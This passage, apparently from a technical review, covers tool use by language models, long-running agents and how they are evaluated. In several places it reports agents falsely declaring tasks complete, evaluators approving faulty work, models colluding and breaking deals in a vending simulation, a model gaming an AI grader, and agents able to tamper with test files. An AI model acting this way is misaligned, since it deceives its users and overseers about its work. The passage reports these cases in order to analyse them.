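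Longer jobs create another difficulty, because a single reward at the end gives little information about which step went wrong. If a model does eight steps well and fails at the ninth, a reward of 0 counts against all nine. *WEFT* (Mao, He et al., 2026) therefore divides each job into small tasks that software can check. The model attempts each task several times from the same saved state, and each attempt that completes the task gets a reward of 1.

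Mao and colleagues also point out that a failure may come from a bug in the tool, an impossible task, or a checking program that rejects a valid solution, rather than from the model. They repaired such faults over three rounds, keeping the tasks and the number of attempts fixed. This cut the rate of tool-call errors in the selected training trajectories by 45.5% and raised scores on three benchmarks by 3.65 to 5.25 percentage points. So the quality of the tools and checkers affects what the model learns as well as what it can do afterwards. Even with good training, these fairly small models were not reliable at long workflows, and the largest scored 26.5% on a benchmark called AutomationBench.

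### What tools add in theory

A calculator clearly helps a model with arithmetic, but it is less clear whether tools let a model do things it could not otherwise do at all. Three mathematical results bear on this question, but they use different assumptions and support rather different conclusions.

Schuurmans (2023) considered external memory in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. A model with a limited context window and no randomness is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. For example, such a machine cannot check whether arbitrarily long strings of brackets have as many closing brackets as opening ones, because the count can exceed its number of states. A Turing machine has a fixed number of states plus unlimited memory, a tape that it can read and write. A *universal* Turing machine can run any computer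 program, given enough time and tape.

Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, to a memory that stores named pieces of text. In each cycle, a small program takes the next prompt from memory, fills in any stored values that the prompt mentions and gives it to the model. The model's output specifies what to write into memory and which prompt to use next. The program follows these instructions and repeats the cycle.

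The prompts imitate U₁₅,₂, a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Each move depends only on the machine's current state and the symbol it is reading. This gives 30 combinations, but one state behaves the same way for both symbols, so the model only has to respond correctly to 29 prompts. Schuurmans tried all 29, and the model got each one right. Connected to unlimited memory, the model can therefore run any program without any change to its network.

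The assumptions are strong, because the memory must be unlimited, which no real memory is, and the model must answer the same way every time over what might be billions of steps. Schuurmans also reports that the model's behaviour was brittle, that some other models failed, and that he could not get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else".

Even if we grant the assumptions, this is weak evidence about general intelligence. The model contributes only a table of 29 responses, which a programmer could write down in a few minutes. A laptop is also universal in this sense if we ignore its limited memory, but that doesn't mean it can do an accountant's job. Universality means only that the machine could run a program for the job, not that it has one.

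Tools may not be necessary for universality. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, write that the earlier result was weakened because the external program that read the model's output did part of the computation. In their construction, the model adds its output to the end of a string of unlimited length while the context window moves along it. They showed that Gemini 1.5 Pro could correctly apply all 2,027 rules needed to imitate U₁₅,₂ this way. Something still has to store the string, so having unlimited storage seems to matter more than whether we call it a tool.

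Lin and Xu ask which answers a model can reach with a tool that it would practically never reach without one. They define a model's *support* as every output it can write with a probability above zero. Earlier work suggested that reinforcement learning on text alone only changes how likely these outputs are, so it cannot find a solution to which the original model gave zero probability. Ordinary language models give almost every string at least a tiny probability, so Lin and Xu mainly use *empirical support*, which includes only outputs with a probability of at least some threshold ε.

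Their proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary box that assigns a random string of m bits to each input and always gives the same string for the same input. A model that can query the box gets the right string every time. Without the box, the model can only guess, and the guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If p is the probability of a complete correct solution with the box, then without it

q = p · 2⁻ᵐ

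For large enough m, q falls below any threshold while p stays above it. The model with the tool can also write everything the model without it can, by not using the tool. Its empirical support is therefore strictly larger.

This states mathematically the earlier point about checking whether the 11:40 has seats. A booking reference is a better example of a random oracle than those seats, because someone who guesses "yes" or "no" about seats has a fair chance of being right. If a railway picks six characters at random from 26 letters and ten digits, a guess at the reference has about one chance in 2.2 billion of being right, however clever the guesser is.

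The proof is less convincing for a code interpreter. Lin and Xu present the oracle as an idealised version of functions such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 random-looking bits. But SHA-256 follows a published procedure that a model could in principle work through in text. The tool therefore saves a lot of work without providing information that the model could not have computed.

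A second theorem covers this case by limiting the number of tokens. A program that checks every number from 1 to 10,000,000 takes a few dozen tokens to write. A model that makes the same checks in words needs at least one step for each number and will run out of context long before the end. For any token limit, some problems are large enough that a model can solve them by this method only with an interpreter.

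The words "by this method" matter because Lin and Xu count two solutions as the same strategy only if they use the same core algorithm. Adding the numbers from 1 to 10,000,000 one by one is infeasible in text, but a model that knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can get 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. The theorem shows that some strategies require a tool, but not how often a model without one could find a shortcut. Many practical problems, such as solving a thousand equations with arbitrary coefficients, probably have no such shortcut.

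Facts present a different problem, because a model can't work out a stranger's birthplace from a general rule. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that answers from facts stored in its network with one that learns to look them up. Each fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Kim Perial, birthplace, United Kingdom". The model that looks facts up writes a request for Kim Perial's birthplace, and a database returns the value.

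They prove that a model that relies on memory needs a number of parameters at least proportional to the number of facts. With a suitable database, a model of some fixed size is enough, however many people the database contains. Odonnat (2026), in slides of the same title, shows that small models behaved much as the theorems predict. To recall at least 95% of the facts, memorising models had to grow in proportion to the dataset, while models with a database stopped needing to grow after a certain point.

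Below that point, even the models that had a database relied mostly on memorisation, and they did badly when Odonnat and his co-authors tested them on a new database. Only models trained on enough facts learned the general rule for writing a query, which worked on databases they had never seen. A model can therefore have a tool available during training and still fail to learn how to use it.

These theorems assume that facts are unrelated. When facts are correlated, Odonnat finds that models can store them in fewer parameters, since one fact helps to predict another. Much human knowledge is correlated in this way. For example, someone who knows that a town is in Portugal can guess the language on its street signs. The proof also assumes that the model has the right retrieval tool, and every question in the experiments specifies whose fact to look up.

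*T1* (2025) gives a similar result for arithmetic. Without a tool, a small model must memorise a table of M³ entries to check whether a + b = c, if each number can take M values. If a tool does the check, the model does not have to memorise any of the table.

### The same model with and without a tool

The most informative experiments compare the same model with and without a tool. Schick and colleagues did this by blocking Toolformer from starting calls. They tested it on three sets of statements, asking it to fill in a missing fact such as a date or a place. With calls blocked, it performed about as well as the ordinary versions of GPT-J, but with calls allowed it beat the best of these by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 percentage points. It also beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times as large. Learning to use tools had evidently not made Toolformer more knowledgeable, since blocking the calls removed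 its advantage.

Lin and Xu compared Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a version they had trained to use Python. They gave each model 256 attempts at each of 512 difficult competition problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The version with Python solved about 79 problems (15.4% of the set) that the text-only model never solved, while the text-only model solved only about nine (1.8%) that the Python version never solved.

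The gain extends beyond problems that a program can solve by brute force. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how well each problem suited standard algorithms. The version with Python had its largest advantage on the most suitable problems, but it also solved about 9% more of the abstract ones. In some of these cases, it used code to test a guess numerically before trying to prove it.

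This comparison isolates the tool's effect less well than the Toolformer one, because the model with Python had also gone through reinforcement learning, while the text-only model was the original Qwen3-8B. Some of the gain could therefore come from the training. However, earlier research had found that models trained by reinforcement learning on text alone often do worse than the original when both get many attempts, so the original is not an especially weak baseline at 256 attempts. Results over 256 attempts show what a model can occasionally do, but someone who needs one correct answer will care more about the first attempt.

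Teaching a model to look up facts rather than memorise them can also help preserve its other abilities. Odonnat's larger experiments used models with between 135 million and 8 billion parameters. Training these models to memorise new facts lowered their scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, while training them to query a database preserved their earlier abilities and took far fewer training steps.

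### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, a dispute began over whether it is fair to test a model without tools. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested models that reason at length before they answer. It used puzzles whose difficulty can be increased gradually. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

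The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. They also began to reason less as the puzzles approached that size, even though they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The Apple group took this as evidence that the models could not reliably carry out exact procedures, and that their reasoning did not generalise as it appeared to.

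Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test had confused reasoning with writing out a long answer. A puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, which at five tokens per move comes to more than 160,000 tokens. When he asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they could write one. He also noticed that some versions of another puzzle the models had failed, River Crossing, had no solution. Lawsen later said that his reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but he was right about River Crossing. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, another reply from 2025, gave models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad for notes, and found that reasoning models with these tools did better than models that did not reason at length.

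The length of the answer explains only part of what the Apple group found. A Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, which would fit in the context, but the models were already failing at around that size. One model could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Writing a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, and a model may well have seen that program thousands of times. Its ability to write the program is therefore weak evidence that it could work out a method for an unfamiliar puzzle.

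It seems to me more useful to separate two abilities here than to pick a winner.

The Apple group tested whether a model can carry out a long procedure without slips, and Lawsen tested whether it can state the procedure. Few people could recite 1,023 moves without an error either, and most would want a pencil or a computer. The program is enough for someone who wants the puzzle solved, but it doesn't show what the network can do alone.

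### Whose competence is it?

The same disagreement arises whenever a tool raises a model's score. Python did the multiplication that produced 3,524,531,882, so a critic can fairly say that the model is no better at arithmetic than before. The case is even clearer with Toolformer, which sent 98.1% of the missing-fact questions to a question-answering tool that was itself a language model with access to retrieved documents. Much of Toolformer's gain therefore came from another model's knowledge.

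But a tool helps only if the model uses it properly. Varoquaux describes how Mistral's assistant Le Chat solves a complicated equation by writing a small Python program. The numerical routines have existed for years, and the hard part is writing a program that calls the right ones. Hao, Jin and colleagues find in *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling via Experiential Knowledge Integration* that models often fail at jobs with several steps because they know too little about their tools or don't apply what they know. Giving them simple knowledge tied to particular cases helped a good deal, while more abstract knowledge about intentions helped only a little. These gains show that success depends partly on what the model knows about its tools, and not only on the tools themselves.

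How much credit the model deserves also depends on the tool. To use a calculator, the model only has to supply the right numbers and operation. A code interpreter can do almost any calculation, but the model has to write the program, so most of what makes the interpreter general comes from the model. A tool that accepts the user's question word for word and returns a finished answer leaves the model with hardly anything to do. One way to measure the model's share is to give several models the same tool, since any difference in their scores must then come from something other than the tool.

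Hendrycks and colleagues object that search can hide poor recall, and they make a similar objection to very long context windows. A model that rereads its entire history may seem to have learned from it, although nothing in the network has changed.

The usual reply is that we judge people by what they can do with their tools. An accountant uses a spreadsheet at work, and her employer doesn't pay her less for it. This seems right if the purpose is to find out what work a system can do and the people in the comparison get the same tools.

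The reply is weaker as an answer to Hendrycks and colleagues. People can usually do something useful without their tools, and they often rely on memory to notice that they need one. A model can get Kim Perial's birthplace by querying a database. But if the traveller who hates early departures asks only for the cheapest train, a model with no memory of the traveller has no particular reason to search its notes for a preference about departure times. The harness could search the notes before every booking and give the model the preference in time, but only because a programmer had anticipated the problem.

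## From single calls to hours of work

A calculator call answers one question, but booking a train or writing a program takes many calls. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined reasoning and tool use in a simple loop. Agents still use much the same loop, as *Slipstream* (2026) describes.

### The loop

At each step of ReAct, the model writes either an action (a request to a tool) or a thought. A thought, such as "the 12:10 is too late, so check the next cheapest train", changes nothing outside the model but stays in the context, where later steps can use it. Formally, Yao and colleagues enlarged the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all pieces of text.

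"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" tested a loop in which PaLM-540B, a Google language model, alternated between reasoning and looking things up on Wikipedia. The model was given a few worked examples and three simple commands for using the site. On Fever, a test of whether claims are true, the loop reached 60.9% accuracy, against 56.3% when the model reasoned without tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on more than one article, the loop did slightly worse, at 27.4% against 29.4%. A hand check of 200 attempts helps explain the mixed result. Invented facts caused 56% of the failures without tools and none of the failures with tools. But 47% of the loop's failures were reasoning errors, including a frequent pattern in which the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

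*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the gains came from alternating thoughts with actions. In household tasks from a text game, it attributes them to how closely the worked examples resembled the task. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning than on worked examples, so the criticism applies less directly to current agents.

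On HotpotQA, ReAct took at most seven steps per attempt. In one recent benchmark listed by *The Agent Board* (2026), runs average 239 rounds, 9.8 million tokens and 89 minutes. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer agents as working in a *workspace*, a lasting set of files, programs and logs, with reusable written procedures called skills.

### Four hours on a music program

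In a March 2026 post, an engineer at Anthropic describes asking for a music production program that runs in the browser. The request was one sentence long. The harness divided the work among three sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model with their own instructions:

1. A planner expanded the sentence into a full specification.
2. A builder wrote the program, working for over two hours.
3. An evaluator opened the program in a browser, clicked through it as a user would and listed what was missing, and the builder then fixed what it could.

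In its first review, the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The job took about four hours and cost $124. The result was far from professional software, but it had a working mixer and arrangement view. The engineer made a short piece of music with it.

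The state of such a job is stored in several places outside the network, which does not change as the job runs. The context window holds recent steps, files hold the specification and the reviews, and the program itself is a record of the work done so far. An earlier version of the harness also used git, which stores successive versions of code. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a further copy in a session log, a complete list of events stored outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

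Agents did not keep good records by default. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* reports that in some sessions agents left features half-built, so the next session began with working out what had been done, and that in later sessions they declared the job finished too early. According to a talk page from the AI Engineer conference, the remedy was to start each project with a list of features, a progress file, a git repository and a start-up script. The list showed whether each feature had passed its tests.

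### What compaction loses

*CompactionRL* (2026) gives a typical procedure for shortening the history. If C is the number of tokens the context may hold and |h| is the length of the history, compaction starts when

C − |h| < T

where T is a chosen reserve. With a limit of 200,000 tokens and a reserve of 20,000, for example, it would start just after 180,000. The model then writes a summary, and the harness replaces the history with that summary and a short stretch of the most recent steps. Many harnesses do this well before the context is full because, as *Slipstream* reports, accuracy falls as the context grows even when all the necessary information is still there.

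Suppose the builder of the music program tried one way of recording sound, found that the browser blocked it, and moved on to the mixer. If the summary lists recording only as unfinished, the builder may try the same method again. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes this problem in coding agents, which use time and tokens rediscovering what they had just learned.

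No summary of fixed length can avoid such losses. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tosses a coin with a tool and has to remember every outcome. A thousand fair tosses contain a thousand bits, so a summary that holds fewer bits must lose some of the outcomes. But the agent could write each outcome to a file and look it up when necessary. Anthropic's session log similarly lets the model go back and read old events. This works only if something prompts the model to look, which is the same difficulty as with the traveller who hates early departures.

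Summaries can also preserve too much. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 compaction prompts from widely used systems and finds that most call for decisions and next steps. A guess made in the first hour can therefore still be part of the plan in the third, when the evidence for or against it is gone. The paper proposes checking each summary entry against the tool results and the previous summary, and deleting entries that contain nothing from either.

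### How errors accumulate

Suppose each step of a job succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and the system never repairs an error. The chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ, which for 100 steps at 99% is about 37%. Now suppose the system notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors. The chance of finishing with no error left is

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

If r is 0.9, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

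| Success per step | Errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | none | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.2% | none | 45% | 0.03% |
| 99.5% | none | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | nine in ten | 90% | 37% |

Without repair, the model would have to make a tenth as many errors to do equally well. That might take a much better model, while an automatic test after each change to a program might catch most of the present model's errors. Repair also adds little work in this example, because 100 steps contain only one error on average.

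Accuracy per step still matters. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s, if it never repairs anything:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. An improvement that looks negligible on a short test can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. Sinha and colleagues relate this to the growth in METR's time horizons, which the next section explains.

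Agents need feedback to repair their work. When Anthropic's engineer asked agents to judge their own work, they tended to praise it even when it was plainly mediocre. The separate evaluator could find the dead record button because it operated the music program. Even this evaluator needed several rounds of tuning, since in early runs it found real faults and then approved the work anyway.

Feedback also has to change what the agent does. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. At the median, the original error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. No response in any run removed the error, but a run with a successful repair would usually not have failed and so would not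 be in the sample. Wang and colleagues also relied on a language model to annotate the runs.

An agent can correct a line of code, but some errors, such as sending the wrong email, can't be undone. Returning the agent to its state before the mistake would have been enough to repair the error in only 35 of the 95 runs.

If errors are not independent, the true success rate can be higher or lower than the estimate. Suppose that half of all jobs are easy, with no errors, and the other half are hard, with 98% success per step. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but the chance of completing 100 steps is about 57% overall and only 13% on the hard jobs. Errors with a common cause are also harder to repair. A builder that misreads the request may write the wrong program and then a test that the wrong program passes. Its repair rate might be nine in ten for typing errors and close to zero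 for misunderstandings.

### Mistakes that stay in the history

Sinha and colleagues tested whether one mistake makes the next more likely. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models answered without reasoning first, even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its attempts.

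To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models coped much better with length but not with the errors. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

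Self-conditioning undermines the 90% figure, because that calculation assumes the system carries on after a repair as if the error had never happened, but the mistake may still be in its context. It doesn't affect the 37% figure above, which counts only runs with no errors.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect in this experiment, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also add far more numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, while the models that answered directly could add no more than about six. The experiment tested 2025 models on an artificial task, and its scoring gave no credit for correcting a mistake. Still, the results fit the view that the models in Apple's Tower of Hanoi test failed because they made mistakes in execution.

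However, reasoning does not always protect a model from earlier mistakes. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), some reasoning models recovered after correctly judging a draft solution to be wrong, but others, notably GPT-OSS-20B, still did much worse than they would have without the draft. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that when seven open models answered science test questions wrongly, they repeated a mistake already in the conversation more than 75% of the time. Some of these repeats would occur by chance, since each question had only three wrong options.

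One remedy is to delete mistakes from the history. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns helped models that answer without reasoning, but in their task nothing outside the conversation depended on the old answers. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. They froze 319 such jobs, edited the history and let another model continue.

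When a truthful note named the mistake and gave the correct value, 66% of the next few entries ended up right, compared with 51% when the note contained no information. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have already saved the correct value. This lowered the share from 50% to 44%, even though the right answer was visible. The two edits differed in more than truthfulness, because the note was a message from the user. Still, the result suggests that compacting an agent's history into a tidy summary in which recording appears to work could do more harm than leaving a messy history of failed attempts.

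### A simulated year in business

Most tests of persistence use simulated businesses, where a year can pass in hours. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had agents run a vending machine. Each decision was simple, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor that lasts a simulated year, with difficult suppliers and many millions of tokens per run. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182, in a version with competing machines. The balance alone does not show how much of that result came from staying coherent and how much from business sense.

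*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each of 16 models a software company to run for 500 simulated days, starting with a million dollars in cash and no customers. The agent had 34 tools for tasks such as pricing, advertising and research, but could not directly see how satisfied customers were or what they would pay. At the start of each week, the harness deleted the agent's history, keeping only a memory file that the agent could edit.

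Each model ran three times. The best runs of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended with $12.6 million, $11.3 million and $2.4 million, and no other model finished above its starting balance. Results varied greatly between runs of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, although all three started from the same random seed. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but its best run ended with only about $365,000, so an agent can keep a company going for 500 days and still manage it badly.

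A fixed set of rules, with no language model, ended with $15.8 million. The comparison is uneven, because Chen and colleagues reported the best result from many settings of these rules, while the models had to learn about the market as they went. Length was only part of the models' problem. In a 50-day version, no tested model finished above its starting balance, though some of the spending may have been investment, since costs in this simulation can come weeks before the revenue they bring.

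### Does persistence add anything new?

Zhang and colleagues call lasting workspaces and reusable skills a decisive leap. The best argument for this is that some information arrives late and is useful only to an agent that remembers what it did much earlier. In *YC-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a start-up for a simulated year, and some of its clients try to cheat it. It can identify them only from its own record of successes and failures. Its context holds just the last 20 turns, so an agent that does not write down the bad clients' names will take them on again.

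On the opposing view, persistence is the same loop with more storage. If someone put the whole client record into one prompt and asked which clients to refuse, this would be an ordinary question for an isolated-task system. Keeping state for a long time is also easy for ordinary software, as the fixed rules in CEO-Bench show. And some of what looked like machinery for persistence turned out to compensate for weaknesses in particular models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic's harness regularly cleared the context and started afresh from notes. With Opus 4.5 the problem disappeared, and Anthropic found the resets unnecessary. (Retained state can still affect scores considerably, as the later discussion of ARC-AGI-3 shows.)

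The failures of long-running agents give some support to each view. Losing track of a goal is mostly a problem of persistence, because a system doing an isolated task has the whole question in front of it. In one run of *MerchantBench* (2026), a simulated online shop, Qwen3.7-Max mistook day 285 for the last day. It stopped filling empty slots on day 282, with 83 days still to go, and corrected the mistake only after day 285 had passed. The harness could probably have prevented this by showing the model a file with the date every morning.

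Repeated dead ends are less specific to long tasks, since ReAct already ran into them within seven steps. More time mainly lets an agent waste more steps on them. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Evidence of both mistakes was on its screen, so better memory would not have helped.

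False reports of completion also resemble an old problem, the confident wrong answer, but persistence makes them worse because later work builds on them. In Pakhomov and colleagues' source data, 1,074 runs ended with the agent declaring its task done, and 393 of those had left a wrong value in place. A person can check an answer before using it, but the rewritten histories suggest that an agent has less reason to check after reading "done" in its own notes.

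## How isolated-task and tool-using systems are evaluated

A multiplication such as 48,317 × 72,946 has one right answer, so a tester can simply compare the system's reply with it. Testers can't mark the music program that way, because many different programs would be acceptable. They therefore design different tests for single answers and for long jobs, and a score of 80% means something quite different on each.

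### Fixed questions and working environments

A fixed-question test consists of questions, known answers and a rule for comparing the system's replies with those answers. AIME25, a set of competition problems, is one example. The system gets everything it needs at the start, so the test can't measure whether it would notice missing information, find it, or recover from a failed action. Many such tests also ignore the reasoning, so a lucky guess on a four-option question gets the same score as a proof.

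OSWorld instead tests a system in a computer environment. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes it as 369 tasks on real desktop systems. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), each task has a written instruction and a snapshot of a virtual computer, which sets the open applications and files. The agent may use the mouse and keyboard for a limited number of steps, then a script inspects the computer and returns a score.

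A train-booking test could follow the same plan, with a copy of a railway's website, a limit of 50 steps and a script that looks for the right ticket in the traveller's account. The agent could return to the list of trains repeatedly within the limit. But a score of zero would not show whether the agent had misread a fare, forgotten the arrival time or run out of steps. An agent could also get a full score despite doing harm elsewhere, such as cancelling the traveller's hotel booking, if the script checks only for the new ticket.

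These tests score the model and its harness together, and most of them pause the environment while the system computes its next action. Later sections discuss both problems.

### pass@k and pass^k

A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same system can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Testers summarise repeated attempts in two ways. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

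pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If a system succeeds on 70% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.7³, or about 34%.

pass@k suits jobs where someone can cheaply recognise a success. A programmer can run three versions of a program against a set of tests and keep the one that passes. A traveller can't usefully buy three tickets and keep the right one.

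*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where a company may handle millions of conversations and each customer gets only one attempt. The agent answers a customer simulated by GPT-4 and follows a written policy while reading and changing a database through tools. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will settle for whichever option saves the most money. The customer's wording varies from run to run, but the correct final state of the database stays the same, so a reliable agent should reach it every time.

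GPT-4o, then among the best models, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have been quite reliable at some tasks and poor at others. (Much better models have since replaced it.)

The average success rate does not show this difference. A system that always succeeds at seven tasks out of ten and never at the other three also averages 70%, but its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 70%. Real systems seem to fall in between. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports results for GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

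Testers can't observe p directly, so they estimate pass^k for each task from n attempts, of which c succeeded:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With seven successes in ten attempts, 35 of the 120 possible sets of three contain only successes, which gives 29%. The estimate equals p³ on average, but an estimate from any one set of ten attempts can be off by several percentage points. Yao and colleagues then average the estimates over all tasks.

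pass^k remains in use, for example in *CAST* (2026). A successor to τ-bench gives the simulated customer tools as well. As *MUA-RL* (2025) explains, this resembles technical support, where the agent may have to talk a customer through changing a setting on the customer's own phone.

### Binary and partial scores

A pass/fail test gives no credit to an agent that completes most of a long task but misses the last step. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) therefore scores each of its 108 tasks against an average of about 27 checkpoints. In one task, the agent claims expenses through an old company website. It has to extract the right amount from messy receipts, find a missing employee number in an earlier report, react to an email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the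 original OSWorld.

*RSIAgent* (2026) states the two scores precisely. If sᵢ is the share of the available points that the system earns on task i, and there are N tasks, then

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks in XLANG Lab's tests, the best binary score, and had a partial score of 54.8%. Completed tasks account for 20.6 points of that partial score, so Opus 4.8 must have earned an average of about 43% of the points on the tasks it didn't complete. On the longest tasks, binary scores fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high.

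Whether to give partial credit depends on the task. A half-edited video may save its owner some work, but an expense claim pays nothing until someone submits it. Partial credit can also make a system look closer to completing whole tasks than it is. If an agent had an independent 94% chance of passing each of a task's 27 checkpoints, its average partial score would be 94%, but it would complete only about 19% of its tasks.

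The two scores can rank systems differently. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% binary and 53.3% partial for its largest model, slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on one measure and slightly behind on the other. The gaps are small and the developer ran its own test, so these results are weak evidence of which system is better. Scores are also comparable only when the systems attempt the same tasks. *RSIAgent* uses an 82-task subset of OSWorld 2.0 that works offline, and its score on all 108 tasks could be different.

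### When the check is wrong

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects, shows how a check on outcomes can reject good work. The system receives a project's code and a description of a fault, edits the code, and succeeds if the result passes hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI announced an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that the description never mentions.

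That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every solution except the one the test writers had in mind, a flawless programmer who had never seen the answers would score at most about 84%. A higher score might then be evidence of memorization rather than skill. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

A check can also accept bad work. In τ-bench, an agent can return an item without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the policy but leaves the database as the test requires. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a driving route can pass if the script checks only the places along the way. XLANG Lab looked for both kinds of error by having people redo the tasks, generating tests for the scoring scripts and reading records of agents' attempts.

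Some results, such as whether an email suits its recipient, are hard to check with a script. XLANG Lab has a language model judge these by answering yes-or-no questions, and limits such judgements to 11.53% of the total score. The limit seems sensible. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, not a measurement, but a model-based check would be most likely to miss this kind of error.

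Tools make cheating easier. A system that answers a fixed question can guess or remember the answer but can't interfere with the scoring, while an agent with a terminal may be able to read or change the test files. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for attempts to cheat in its records, and several people then review the suspicious cases and rescore them if necessary.

### METR's time horizon

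A percentage depends on which tasks the testers happened to choose. METR tries to give a more interpretable number by describing tasks by the time people need for them. It calculates a system's *time horizon* in three steps:

1. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.
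2. METR runs the AI system six times on each task.
3. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the curve as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

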